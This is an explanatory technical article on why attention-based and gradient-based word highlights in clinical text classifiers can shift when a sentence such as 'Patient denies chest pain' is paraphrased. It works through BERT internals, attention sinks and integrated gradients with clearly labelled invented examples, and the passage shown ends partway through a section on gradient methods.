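# Stability of attention and gradient rationales when clinical text is paraphrased

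## How a model's highlighted words are produced

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a passage of text. Clinical researchers build classifiers to process notes that nobody has time to read in full. A classifier might flag every record in which a patient had chest pain, or estimate the risk of an operation. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, whose millions of parameters don't directly show why a note received its label. Developers therefore often present the label with the input words that supposedly drove it, coloured or ranked by a score. Those words, or their scores, are the model's rationale. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *From outputs to insights*, call this kind of rationale extractive because it is a subset of the input, and call explanations that a model writes as new text abstractive.

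Attention weights and gradient-based attributions are two common types of score for highlighting words. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that the network assigns to a piece of text when it combines information from all the pieces. The network already computes these weights to produce its output. Gradient-based attributions require an extra calculation, which measures how the output changes as a word's numerical representation changes. Both methods produce a sentence with some words coloured in, and the colours alone don't show which method was used.

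### A sentence and its paraphrase

A classifier that only decides whether a note records chest pain as present or absent might be given the sentence "Patient denies chest pain". Clinicians routinely write "denies" when a patient who is asked about a symptom does not report it, so the correct label is "absent". Another doctor might have written "The patient has no chest pain", a paraphrase that changes the wording but keeps the clinical meaning and the correct label. Both sentences are invented for illustration.

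"Denies", "no" and "ruled out" are negation cues, words that mark a finding as absent. Clinical notes are full of them because much of diagnosis involves excluding possibilities, and doctors record what they have excluded. The words for the finding therefore cannot determine the label on their own. "Patient reports chest pain" and "Patient denies chest pain" have opposite labels but differ only in the verb. "Patient" appears in most notes and carries no information about the finding. A clinician asked to underline the evidence in "Patient denies chest pain" would probably underline "denies" and "chest pain", and in the paraphrase "no" and "chest pain". Both cues negate the finding, but they have no sequence of letters in common, are different parts of speech and appear at different places in the sentence.

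### From the sentence to a score

Many clinical classifiers are based on BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a network first trained on general text and then adapted ("fine-tuned") to individual tasks. To process "Patient denies chest pain", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split into pieces. The tokenizer also adds a special classification token at the start and a separator token at the end. If every word stays whole, the sentence becomes six tokens and its paraphrase becomes eight.

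Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two main BERT models. The vector is the sum of three learned parts, which represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. Even "patient" starts with slightly different numbers in the two sentences, because it moves back one place.

The vectors pass through a stack of 12 layers. The central operation in each layer is attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it:

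$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value; $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are these vectors stacked into tables. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is their match score. If the entries of the two vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The layer therefore divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep them moderate, because very large scores would put the softmax in a range where its gradients are too small for training to change it much. The softmax turns the scaled scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

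Suppose the classification token's scaled match scores are 1.0 for "Patient", 2.0 for "denies", 0.5 for "chest", 1.5 for "pain" and 0 for each of the two special tokens. Raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total gives weights of about 0.15, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.25 for the four words and 0.05 for each special token. The classification token's new vector would then be a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, with "denies" given 41% of the weight. Because the weights must sum to 1, an increase in one token's weight reduces the total left for the others.

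A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The smaller BERT has 12 heads per layer, each using queries of length 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs, projects them back to 768 numbers, adds the token's previous vector (a residual connection), and passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network. After several layers, the vector at the position of "pain" also contains information about "denies". This mixing is one reason attention can move between words when the wording changes.

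After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector at the classification token, which Devlin and colleagues write as $C$. A final learned matrix $W$, with one row per label, turns $C$ into probabilities through $\text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$. For the example sentence, a well-trained model might give 0.97 to "absent" and 0.03 to "present".

The classification token becomes a useful summary only through fine-tuning. BERT's pre-training uses it to predict whether one passage follows another. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) traced contributions with a gradient-based method and found that, in the pre-trained model, the token draws most of its context from the tokens around the first separator, which sits between the two passages. The summary still loses information after fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as a bottleneck that drops useful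 information held by other tokens and by intermediate layers, and *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) explores classifiers that add some of that information back. In such a classifier, the attention weights leading into the last classification vector account for only part of how the words determine the label.

### Which attention weights reach the screen

With 12 layers and 12 heads, BERT computes 144 separate tables of attention weights for one sentence. "Patient denies chest pain" has six tokens (four words and two special tokens), so each table has 36 weights, for a total of 5,184. Highlighting the words requires only four scores, one per word. The usual method is to average the last layer's tables over its heads and use the row for the classification token, on the reasoning that this row feeds the vector from which the model computes its answer.

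Each of these choices can change which word ranks highest. The table below uses invented weights for a model with two heads per layer. The model, sentence and prediction are the same in every row.

| Weights displayed | Patient | denies | chest | pain | Special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, head A, from the classification token | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Last layer, head B, from the classification token | **0.60** | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
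| Last layer, average of both heads | **0.35** | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Layer before the last, average of both heads | 0.15 | **0.35** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Last layer, average, from "pain" | 0.05 | 0.25 | **0.40** | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Head A puts half its attention weight on the negation cue, but head B puts even more on "Patient", so "Patient" ranks first when the heads are averaged. One layer down, the negation cue ranks first again. If the display starts from "pain", "chest" ranks first. Anyone who compares the highlights of two sentences therefore has to use the same layer, starting word and method of combining heads for both, and should probably repeat the comparison with other choices.

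Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3 to grade how ill a patient is before surgery. They averaged the final layer's attention over all heads, merged word pieces, and listed the 30 phrases with the most attention. Their model is a decoder with no classification token, and each token can draw only on tokens to its left, so they read the weights from the final output token. For one seriously ill patient, the list included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old". In other cases, some high-scoring tokens were nonspecific or administrative, and Chen and colleagues treat the displays as exploratory.

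Before training, they removed standard English stopwords (very frequent function words) from the free text of earlier discharge notes. Common stopword lists include "no". Such a list would reduce "The patient has no chest pain" to "patient chest pain" but leave "Patient denies chest pain" unchanged. The model could not use the negation in the first sentence, and no highlight could mark it.

### Three ways of scoring a word by gradient

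Gradient methods treat the trained classifier as a function $F$ from the input vectors to one number, usually the score or probability of the predicted label. Let $x_i$ be the input vector of token $i$. The plain gradient is

$$g_i=\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient $g_i$ has 768 entries, each giving the rate at which the output changes when the matching entry of the token's vector changes slightly. To get one number per token, developers commonly take the length of $g_i$. This score has no sign, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a token but not which label the token pushes the model towards. Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, compute such token gradients for a model that picks the underlying cause of death from death certificates. They use the variance of these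 gradients to rank certificates by difficulty, but colour the words using integrated gradients.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding entry of the vector and adds up the products:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{m} x_{i,m}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{i,m}}$$

The score now has a sign. A positive value means that, to a first approximation, the token raises the output compared with a vector of zeros in its place.

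Both methods use only the slope at the actual input, which can mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output grows with the amount of evidence $t$ but stops at 1, so that $F(t)=\min(t,1)$, and the input has $t=2$. The slope there is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give the evidence a score of zero, although removing all of it would lower the output from 1 to 0.

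Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid this, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method chooses a neutral baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_{i}(x)=(x_{i}-x'_{i})\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{i}}\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ runs over single entries of the input, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its entries. In the levelling-off example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which equals the change in output. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that the scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$ for any differentiable $F$. The method also meets a requirement called sensitivity: if the input differs from the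 baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must receive a nonzero score. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that plain-gradient methods do not address this requirement. If the baseline is all zeros and the gradient is taken only at the real input, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the true value, and that the choice of baseline remains an open question. Text has no baseline as obvious as an all-black picture is for images, so developers tend to use a vector of zeros or a row of padding tokens.

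When a sentence contains a negation, the choice of baseline can change which words integrated gradients highlights. A simplified version of the chest-pain classifier has two inputs, $p$, which is 1 if the sentence mentions the finding, and $n$, which is 1 if it contains a negation cue. Its score for "present" is $F=p(1-n)$. In both example sentences, $p=n=1$ and $F=0$. The plain gradient is 0 for the finding and −1 for the cue, and gradient times input gives the same values, so either display would colour only the cue. Integrated gradients gives +½ to the finding and −½ to the cue from an empty baseline ($p=n=0$), but 0 and −1 from a baseline that mentions the finding without a cue ($p=1$, $n=0$). Each score is correct by its own definition. The scores differ because a negation cue works only in combination with a finding, and a method that gives each word one number has to divide their joint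 effect between them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* lists interactions between features among the issues it does not address.

### From token scores to highlighted words

The methods above score tokens, so the scores of a split word's tokens must be combined before the word can be highlighted. If the tokenizer had split "denies" into "den" and "ies", with scores of 0.18 and 0.06, the word would score 0.24 by adding, 0.18 by taking the larger score and 0.12 by averaging. It would rank above "patient", at 0.15, under the first two rules but below it under averaging. Averaging penalises words that the tokenizer splits, which in clinical text are often specialised terms.

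A cut-off then turns scores into a highlight. Mendez Guzman and colleagues mention two common rules. One picks the span of text with the highest total score, and the other picks the top-k set, the $k$ tokens with the highest individual scores. The top-k set doesn't show how close a word came to the cut-off. With $k=2$, a word scoring 0.151 can be highlighted while one scoring 0.149 is not, and a tiny change in either score would swap them. $k$ also has to suit the length of the text, since a $k$ of 15 would highlight every word of either chest-pain sentence.

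The words shown as highlighted depend on more than the attribution formula. In *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a model to predict whether a kidney tumour is malignant, partly from the text of CT reports. They ran integrated gradients with 50 steps, summed the absolute values over each token's vector, averaged the pieces of split words, dropped every token of one or two characters as trivial, and kept the 15 highest-scoring words per report. "Greater", "irregularly" and "huge" had the highest average scores across the data. This method is reasonable for their question, but in the chest-pain pair it would exclude "no" whatever its score, while "denies", "the" and "has" could still be highlighted. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so words that count for and against malignancy look the same. Popescu and colleagues keep the sign,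 and show words that support the predicted cause of death in green and words that count against it in red.

### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a display highlights "denies" and "pain" in the first sentence and "patient" and "pain" in the paraphrase, while the prediction stays at "absent". The rationale has changed, and its stability is how little it changes between an input and its paraphrase. If the second highlight were "no" and "pain", the words would still differ but their roles would match, so whether the rationale is stable would depend on how one counts overlap. Mendez Guzman and colleagues use a broader term, robustness, for rationales that remain reliable across varied inputs and conditions.

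Plausibility is agreement with the reasons a human reader would give. Highlights on "denies" and "pain" are plausible, while a highlight on "patient" is not. Faithfulness is agreement with what the model used to reach its prediction, which a clinician's opinion cannot establish. If a hospital's negative findings nearly all follow the template "Patient denies …" and its positive findings begin with the symptom, a model trained there could learn to treat "patient" itself as a sign of absence. A highlight on "patient" would then be faithful, and stable across the pair, despite being implausible. If the same model's highlight fell on "denies" instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful.

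In one example from Popescu and colleagues' paper, the model predicted the wrong cause of death for a certificate, yet the word scores mainly supported the correct cause and only slightly supported the predicted one. An expert who saw the highlighting without the prediction might well have approved of it.

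## Why attention can move from "denies" to "patient"

Suppose one attention head in the last layer of the chest-pain classifier processes "Patient denies chest pain" and assigns match scores of 2.0 to "denies", 1.3 to "chest", 1.1 to "pain" and 0.9 to "patient". Softmax converts these to weights of about 0.45, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.15, so a display would colour "denies" most strongly. For "The patient has no chest pain", the same head gives "patient" the largest weight and "no" the fourth largest. The classifier predicts "absent" for both sentences. These numbers are invented and omit the special tokens for simplicity.

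| Word | Weight in the original | Weight after deleting "denies" | Weight in the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| denies | **0.45** | – | – |
| chest | 0.22 | **0.40** | 0.17 |
| pain | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| patient | 0.15 | 0.27 | **0.38** |
| no | – | – | 0.14 |
| has | – | – | 0.10 |
| the | – | – | 0.06 |

The paraphrase doesn't contain "denies", so the 45% of the weight that "denies" held has to go to other words. This only partly explains the shift to "patient". Deleting "denies" and dividing the remaining weights by their total (renormalising) raises "patient" from 0.15 to 0.27 but leaves it last, because dividing every weight by the same number can't change their order.

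The ratio of two weights in a head depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}=e^{\,s_i-s_j}$$

In the original, "patient" scores 0.4 below "chest", so the ratio of their weights is 0.67. In the paraphrase the ratio is 0.38/0.17, or about 2.2, so "patient" must now score 0.8 above "chest", a relative rise of 1.2. Adding "the", "has" and "no" can't produce such a rise. If "patient", "chest" and "pain" had kept their old scores, "patient" would have a weight of about 0.16 in the paraphrase and rank behind "chest", "no" and "pain".

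This rule holds within one head, but many displays average several heads, and the order of words by average weight can change even when no score does. Suppose head A gives "denies" 0.90, "patient" 0.08 and "chest" 0.02, while head B gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. "Chest" averages 0.31 and "patient" 0.19. After "denies" is deleted, "patient" has 0.80 in head A and 0.33 in head B, an average of 0.57, and "chest" averages 0.43. The order changes because head A had only a tenth of its weight on these two words, and renormalising widened the gap between them from 0.06 to 0.60. Plotting the heads separately would show this.

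In a single head, a word's score is the dot product of the classification token's query and the word's key. The paraphrase can change both, because each is computed from a vector that depends on the whole sentence. A developer can separate the two effects by combining the query from one sentence with the keys from the other. If "patient" ranks first with the original query and the paraphrase's keys, the shift comes from the word vectors. If it ranks first with the paraphrase's query and the original keys, the shift comes from the classification token's vector.

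### Negation stored at another word's position

By the last layer, the vector at the position of "patient" also reflects other words in the text. *On Identifiability in Transformers* measured this mixing in the smaller BERT, before any fine-tuning, on 408 examples from a corpus of paraphrases. For each hidden vector, the paper computed how strongly the vector responds to small changes in each input token, and what share of the total response is due to the token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors responded more to some other token than to the one at their own position.

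Mixing could produce the shift if, during fine-tuning, the classification token's query comes to match keys that encode a negated finding. In the original sentence, the vector at "denies" would be the best match. In the paraphrase, the earlier layers would copy the negation from "no" into the vector at "patient", which would then be the best match. The last layer would still draw on the negation, but from a different position, so the display would colour "patient" instead of "denies".

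Mixing could explain the shift in this pair, but the measurements don't make that likely. The examples averaged 58 tokens, so the original token's 10.7% share was about six times the 1.7% it would get from an equal split. A learned linear map could also recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors. Mixing was mostly local, with the nearest neighbours contributing most. "Denies" is right next to "patient" in the original, while "no" is two words away in the paraphrase, so distance alone would predict more negation at "patient" in the original. Mixing could therefore explain the shift only in combination with some other difference between the sentences, such as the vector at "no" matching the query less well than the vector at "denies" did.

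A probe, which is a small classifier that receives only the vector at "patient", can test whether that vector contains information about the negation. The probe is trained to distinguish pairs such as "The patient has no chest pain" and "The patient has chest pain". It should fail on the input vectors, which encode only the word and its position, and succeed on the vectors that enter the last layer. Success there would show that the information is present. Testing whether the classifier being explained uses that information requires an intervention, such as swapping in the vector from the affirmative sentence.

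### Words that collect spare attention

The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token is useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the tokens that receive the surplus weight. It defines an attention sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries little information. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of the heads. In BERT, the usual sinks are the classification and separator tokens, and punctuation in the deepest layers. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) interprets the weight on the separator as a "no-op", a way for a head to add almost nothing.

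If "patient" were a sink in the paraphrase, we could infer little about the prediction from its attention weight of 0.38. The evidence that it might be one is indirect. Su and colleagues report that sinks in decoder models also form on delimiters and on words with weak meaning. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes secondary sinks in 11 model families. These appear mostly in the middle layers, vary in how long they last, and attract less attention than the main sink but still a sizeable share. Neither finding concerns nouns like "patient" in a fine-tuned clinical classifier.

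Sinks at the start of a text depend more on position than on meaning. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports an experiment with a fixed token inserted at different positions. Near the start, for instance in second position, the inserted token drew attention away from the first token, but beyond about 16 tokens the first token became the sink again. In a decoder that reads no start marker, a first-token sink would give "patient" more weight in the original sentence, where it comes first, than in the paraphrase, which begins with "The". This counts against the sink explanation. The sink could still move to "patient" as the second word of the paraphrase, but an experiment with one inserted token doesn't establish that an ordinary noun would behave the same way.

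Special tokens that act as sinks can also exaggerate a shift. Some displays hide these tokens and rescale the remaining words' weights to sum to 1. If the special tokens held 80% of the weight in both chest-pain sentences, the displayed 0.15 and 0.38 for "patient" would correspond to actual weights of 0.03 and 0.076. The head would have moved less than 5% of its attention to "patient", but the display would show a new top word. Printing the special tokens' weights beside the highlighted text is enough to detect this.

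A developer can check whether "patient" is a sink by looking at the weight it receives from every other token, both in the original sentence and in unrelated ones such as "The patient has two sisters". A sink's weight stays high in all these cases. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token whose total received attention exceeds the average total by a factor $\tau$, which one earlier study set at 1,000. Each token distributes a total of 1, so the average total received is also 1, and no token in an eight-token input can receive more than 8. Short clinical sentences therefore need a far lower threshold.

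Even a confirmed sink can matter to the output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two mechanisms that look identical in an attention map. In a no-op, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so a head that puts its weight there adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, the sink's value vector has ordinary length, and the head adds roughly the same vector to every token. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, they found sinks whose value vectors were under a fifth of the baseline length in the early to middle layers and of ordinary length in the deeper layers. Setting the value vectors of the no-op sinks to zero made little difference to the final layer, while removing the contribution of the broadcast sinks changed it.

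For the chest-pain pair, the two mechanisms have opposite implications. A no-op at "patient" would make the highlight irrelevant to the answer, while a broadcast could be distributing the negation itself from that position. Fesser and colleagues prove a bound that links the two cases to the attention weights. If every query gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, and the head's output is never longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

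$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With $\delta=0.2$ and $V_{\max}=5$, a sink that holds 95% of the weight can't have a value vector longer than about 0.47. At the 0.38 that "patient" receives, the bound is about 8.7, which is more than $V_{\max}$ and so rules nothing out. At moderate weights, then, the value vector has to be measured directly. These experiments used image models, and nobody should assume that the same proportions of the two mechanisms hold in a clinical text classifier.

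*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) shows directly that the attention map can change while the answer stays nearly the same. The paper studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In those with full attention, removing a sink among the image tokens shifted its attention to the sink in the text rather than to the object the question was about.

### Large weights on short vectors

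Because a head multiplies each value vector by its weight before adding, a long vector with a small weight can contribute more than a short vector with a large one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector that token $j$ supplies after the value and output matrices have transformed it. They propose scoring a token by the length of the whole term, $\|\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\|$. With invented lengths for the paraphrase, the ranking changes as follows.

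| Word | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient | **0.38** | 0.4 | 0.152 |
| chest | 0.17 | 1.0 | **0.170** |
| pain | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.150 |
| no | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| has | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| the | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.018 |

"Patient" loses first place to "chest", and its lead over "pain" almost disappears. For "chest" to overtake "patient", the vector at "patient" has to be less than 45% as long as the vector at "chest", since 0.17/0.38 is about 0.45. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the smaller BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that vector lengths within a head typically range from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. A vector at the bottom of this range is about 64% as long as one at the top, so "patient" would lose first place only if its vector were unusually short.

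Some tokens have unusually short vectors. For the separator token, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled, which supports the no-op interpretation. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that words that were rarer in BERT's training data had longer vectors. Frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length, but only 0.06 with attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words through their shorter vectors, which attention weights alone don't show.

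The word frequencies in this finding come from general text, where "no" is much more common than "patient". In a BERT model trained only on such text, the discount is probably larger for "no". A model trained further on hospital notes, where "patient" is extremely common, might discount "patient" as well, although Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test one. For a given classifier, computing weight times length for both sentences would show whether "patient" still leads in the paraphrase. Length alone doesn't determine a word's effect on the label, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and the final label depends on direction.

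The weights are even less informative in long notes. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that different attention weights can give exactly the same output when an input has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries (64 in BERT). For example, suppose three words have the value vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the output (1, 1), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The third word could therefore rank first or last without affecting later layers. For a 512-token input to BERT, one row of weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without changing the head's output.

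The chest-pain sentences have six and eight tokens, which is too few for the proof to apply. The problem arises when a classifier reads the whole note and only one sentence in it changes. A developer can then subtract the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and plot the remainder, which the paper calls effective attention. In the paper's experiments, this removed the peak on the separator token in BERT's middle layers. If it also removes a highlight on "patient", the shift was in the part of the weights that has no effect on the output.

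### Heads that follow position or grammar

Different heads in one layer can respond to different properties of a sentence. *What Does BERT Look At?* found heads that specialise in particular grammatical relations. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT’s attention change when you fine-tune?*, asked whether any heads specialise in negation. They used sentences annotated with the negation cue and the words it affects, and treated each of the smaller BERT's 144 heads as a classifier. For each head, they classified a word as negated if that word's largest attention weight was on the cue.

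Zhao and Bethard scored the heads by F1, which combines precision (the share of words counted as negated that really are) and recall (the share of negated words that the head finds). The best head, the fourth in layer 8, reached 53.8 out of 100. Counting every word as negated scores 50.7, but with a precision of 34.0, compared with the head's 76.2. This head did best on both kinds of text they tried, Sherlock Holmes stories and reviews. In a regression, its weight on the cue depended much more on whether the cue affected a word than on how far the word was from the cue. The average head scored 9.0, with a recall of 5.2%, so it linked only about one affected word in twenty to the cue.

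Fine-tuning the model to detect negated words raised the best head to 67.7 and the average head to 11.1, while fine-tuning on arbitrary word labels left them at 53.1 and 9.0. The larger versions of BERT and of the related model RoBERTa improved no more than they did with arbitrary labels, and may represent negation differently. A display that averages the last layer would leave out the head in layer 8. Zhao and Bethard also measured attention from the affected words to the negation cue, whereas clinical displays usually show attention from the classification token.

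An attention head that finds one cue may not find its paraphrase. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied a comparable case, ambiguous nouns, in the Pythia family of decoder models. In "She liked the marinated lamb", the word "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. Two heads in the 14-million-parameter model attended strongly to such cues. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase such as "sort of" between the cue and the noun, one of these heads switched to the word directly before the noun. When they replaced the adjectives with other types of cue, the heads that responded to verbs were almost entirely different from those that responded to nouns. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads kept attending to the cue through both changes.

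Replacing the verb "denies" with the determiner "no" could make a head tuned to verbs lose the cue. But this grammatical change alone would not move the highlight to "patient". A head that follows the main verb would move from "denies" to "has", and a head that follows the subject would highlight "patient" in both sentences. The distance to the finding does not change either, because "denies" and "no" both come directly before "chest".

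The words' positions in the sentence do change. The second word is "denies" in the original and "patient" in the paraphrase. A head that attends mostly to the second word would produce this shift, whatever the words mean. The weights from the start of this section could, for example, be the average of two heads, one driven by position and one by content.

| Word | Position head, original | Content head, original | Position head, paraphrase | Content head, paraphrase |
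|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.06 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.16 |
| denies | **0.80** | 0.10 | – | – |
| chest | 0.08 | **0.36** | 0.08 | **0.26** |
| pain | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| no | – | – | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| has | – | – | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| the | – | – | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The content head puts the most weight on "chest" in both sentences, and its weight on "patient" falls. The position head alone causes the change in the displayed average.

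The original pair changes the article, the verb and the cue at once, so it can't separate their effects. Two intermediate sentences would test whether position explains the shift. "The patient denies chest pain" keeps the cue but makes "patient" the second word. If the highlight moves to "patient" here, position is responsible, because the negation is unchanged. "Patient has no chest pain" replaces the cue but keeps "patient" first, so a position head would highlight "has".

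### A negation split between two words

"Denies" is both the main verb and the negation cue. The paraphrase splits these roles between "has" and "no", and an attention display scores each word separately. If the display scored "has no" as one phrase, its combined weight of 0.24 would rank second, above "chest" and "pain" but below "patient" at 0.38. The split can therefore explain why no single cue dominates the paraphrase, but not the rise of "patient".

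"No" may also be a weaker match than "denies" because it is less specific. In clinical notes, "denies" nearly always introduces a symptom, whereas "no" also appears in phrases such as "no change in medication" and "no follow-up needed". A classifier trained to detect symptoms can learn to respond strongly to "denies" on its own, but it has to combine "no" with the words after it. Earlier layers may do this by adding the negation to the vectors at "chest" and "pain". The highlight would then fall on "chest pain", whose vectors already include the negation.

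If the highlight leaves the negation cue in "Patient has no chest pain" but stays on it in "The patient denies chest pain", the shift depends on the form of the cue rather than the article. A developer can test other cues in the same frame, such as "Patient is without chest pain" and "Patient is free of chest pain". A drop that occurs only with short function words suggests that the split is the cause. If the combined weight of the phrase stays near the 0.45 that "denies" had, the attention has only spread across the phrase. In the constructed example, the combined weight falls to 0.24, so nearly half of it has moved outside the phrase.

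### When "patient" predicts the label

The classifier might really use "patient" as evidence, as it could at the hospital with the "Patient denies" template. Suppose 500 of 1,000 training sentences there contain the word, and 450 of those are labeled "absent", compared with 200 of the 500 without it. A model using only this word could assign "absent" a probability of 90% when "patient" appears and 40% when it doesn't.

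Such a correlation doesn't by itself explain a shift, since "patient" appears in both chest-pain sentences. Relying on "patient" also adds little when "denies" already determines the answer. The word becomes useful when the model doesn't process the negation cue well. If the training notes contain thousands of examples of "denies" and very few of "no", the model may rely on "patient" in the sentence that uses "no". The prediction would still be correct, but for the wrong reason, and the highlight on "patient" would correctly warn readers of this.

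The training data can show whether the model had the opportunity to learn an association between "patient" and "absent". The comparison has to hold the cue fixed, for example by using only sentences without "denies", because "patient" and "denies" occur together too often for a raw count to separate them. The model's behaviour is more direct evidence. "The patient has chest pain" and "She has chest pain" should both receive the label "present". If the probability of "absent" is clearly higher for the sentence with "patient", and the same difference appears across many findings, the model has learned the association. Mixing and sinks would not produce this difference, because neither makes the word itself count as evidence of absence.

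### Published cases of attention on a negating word

*Knowledge-guided convolutional networks for chemical-disease relation extraction* (Zhou, Lang and colleagues, 2019) gives a biomedical example in which attention either picked out a negating word or failed to. The paper's models decide whether an article reports that a chemical causes a disease. One input linked the drug fludrocortisone to hyperkalemia (high blood potassium) through the words "reversed" and "induced". The drug had reversed the condition, so the correct answer was that the drug did not cause it.

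Zhou and colleagues' full model, which drew on a database of known chemical and disease relations, gave more attention to "reversed" and answered correctly. A version without that knowledge gave all the words nearly equal attention and answered wrongly. They suggest that the missing knowledge caused the nearly equal attention. Across the whole test set, the full model had an F1 of 71.28 and the reduced version 58.07. But the database already covered all 1,500 articles in the dataset, and the full model's F1 fell to 61.35 when they removed the entries drawn from those articles.

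The example shows that two models can distribute attention very differently over the same negating word. However, Zhou and colleagues compared two models on one input, whereas the chest-pain pair compares two wordings in one model. Their two models also gave different answers. Their networks used convolutions, which combine up to five neighbouring tokens before the attention step, so the weight on "reversed" may partly reflect the words around it. They chose a single input for illustration, so the example does not show how often the full model highlights such words.

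No published study appears to document the exact shift from "denies" to "patient" under a paraphrase. The chest-pain pair therefore illustrates what the attention mechanism allows, but it is unknown how often clinical classifiers behave this way.

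## Whether gradient-based highlights hold steadier

Gradient scores avoid some of the causes of attention drift. They don't have to sum to 1 across the sentence, so removing "denies" doesn't automatically redistribute its score to the remaining words, and a word that doesn't affect the classifier's output can score zero in both wordings. They also cover the whole calculation from the input vectors to the label. If earlier layers copy the negation from "no" into the vector at "patient", the gradient traces that contribution back to "no", because the input vectors have not yet mixed. A large attention weight on a sink doesn't by itself give that word a large gradient, because the gradient measures how much the output changes when the word's vector changes.

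Position still matters because BERT's input vectors include it. If a head responds to the second word in the sentence, the gradient can highlight "denies" in the original and "patient" in the paraphrase. A word's gradient also depends on which other words are present, which gives rewording a new way to move the highlights.

### The negation model in full

The simplified chest-pain classifier, whose score for "present" is $F=p(1-n)$, with $p$ for the finding and $n$ for the negation cue, shows how this dependence works. A third input $u$, which is 1 if the sentence contains "patient", doesn't appear in the formula. The slopes are

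$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p}=1-n,\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial n}=-p,\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}=0$$

All three inputs are 1 in both example sentences, so the plain gradient is 0 for "patient" and still 0 for the finding and −1 for the cue. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives "patient" 0, but it gives the finding +½ and the cue −½, because the slope at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path is $1-\alpha$ for the finding and $-\alpha$ for the cue.

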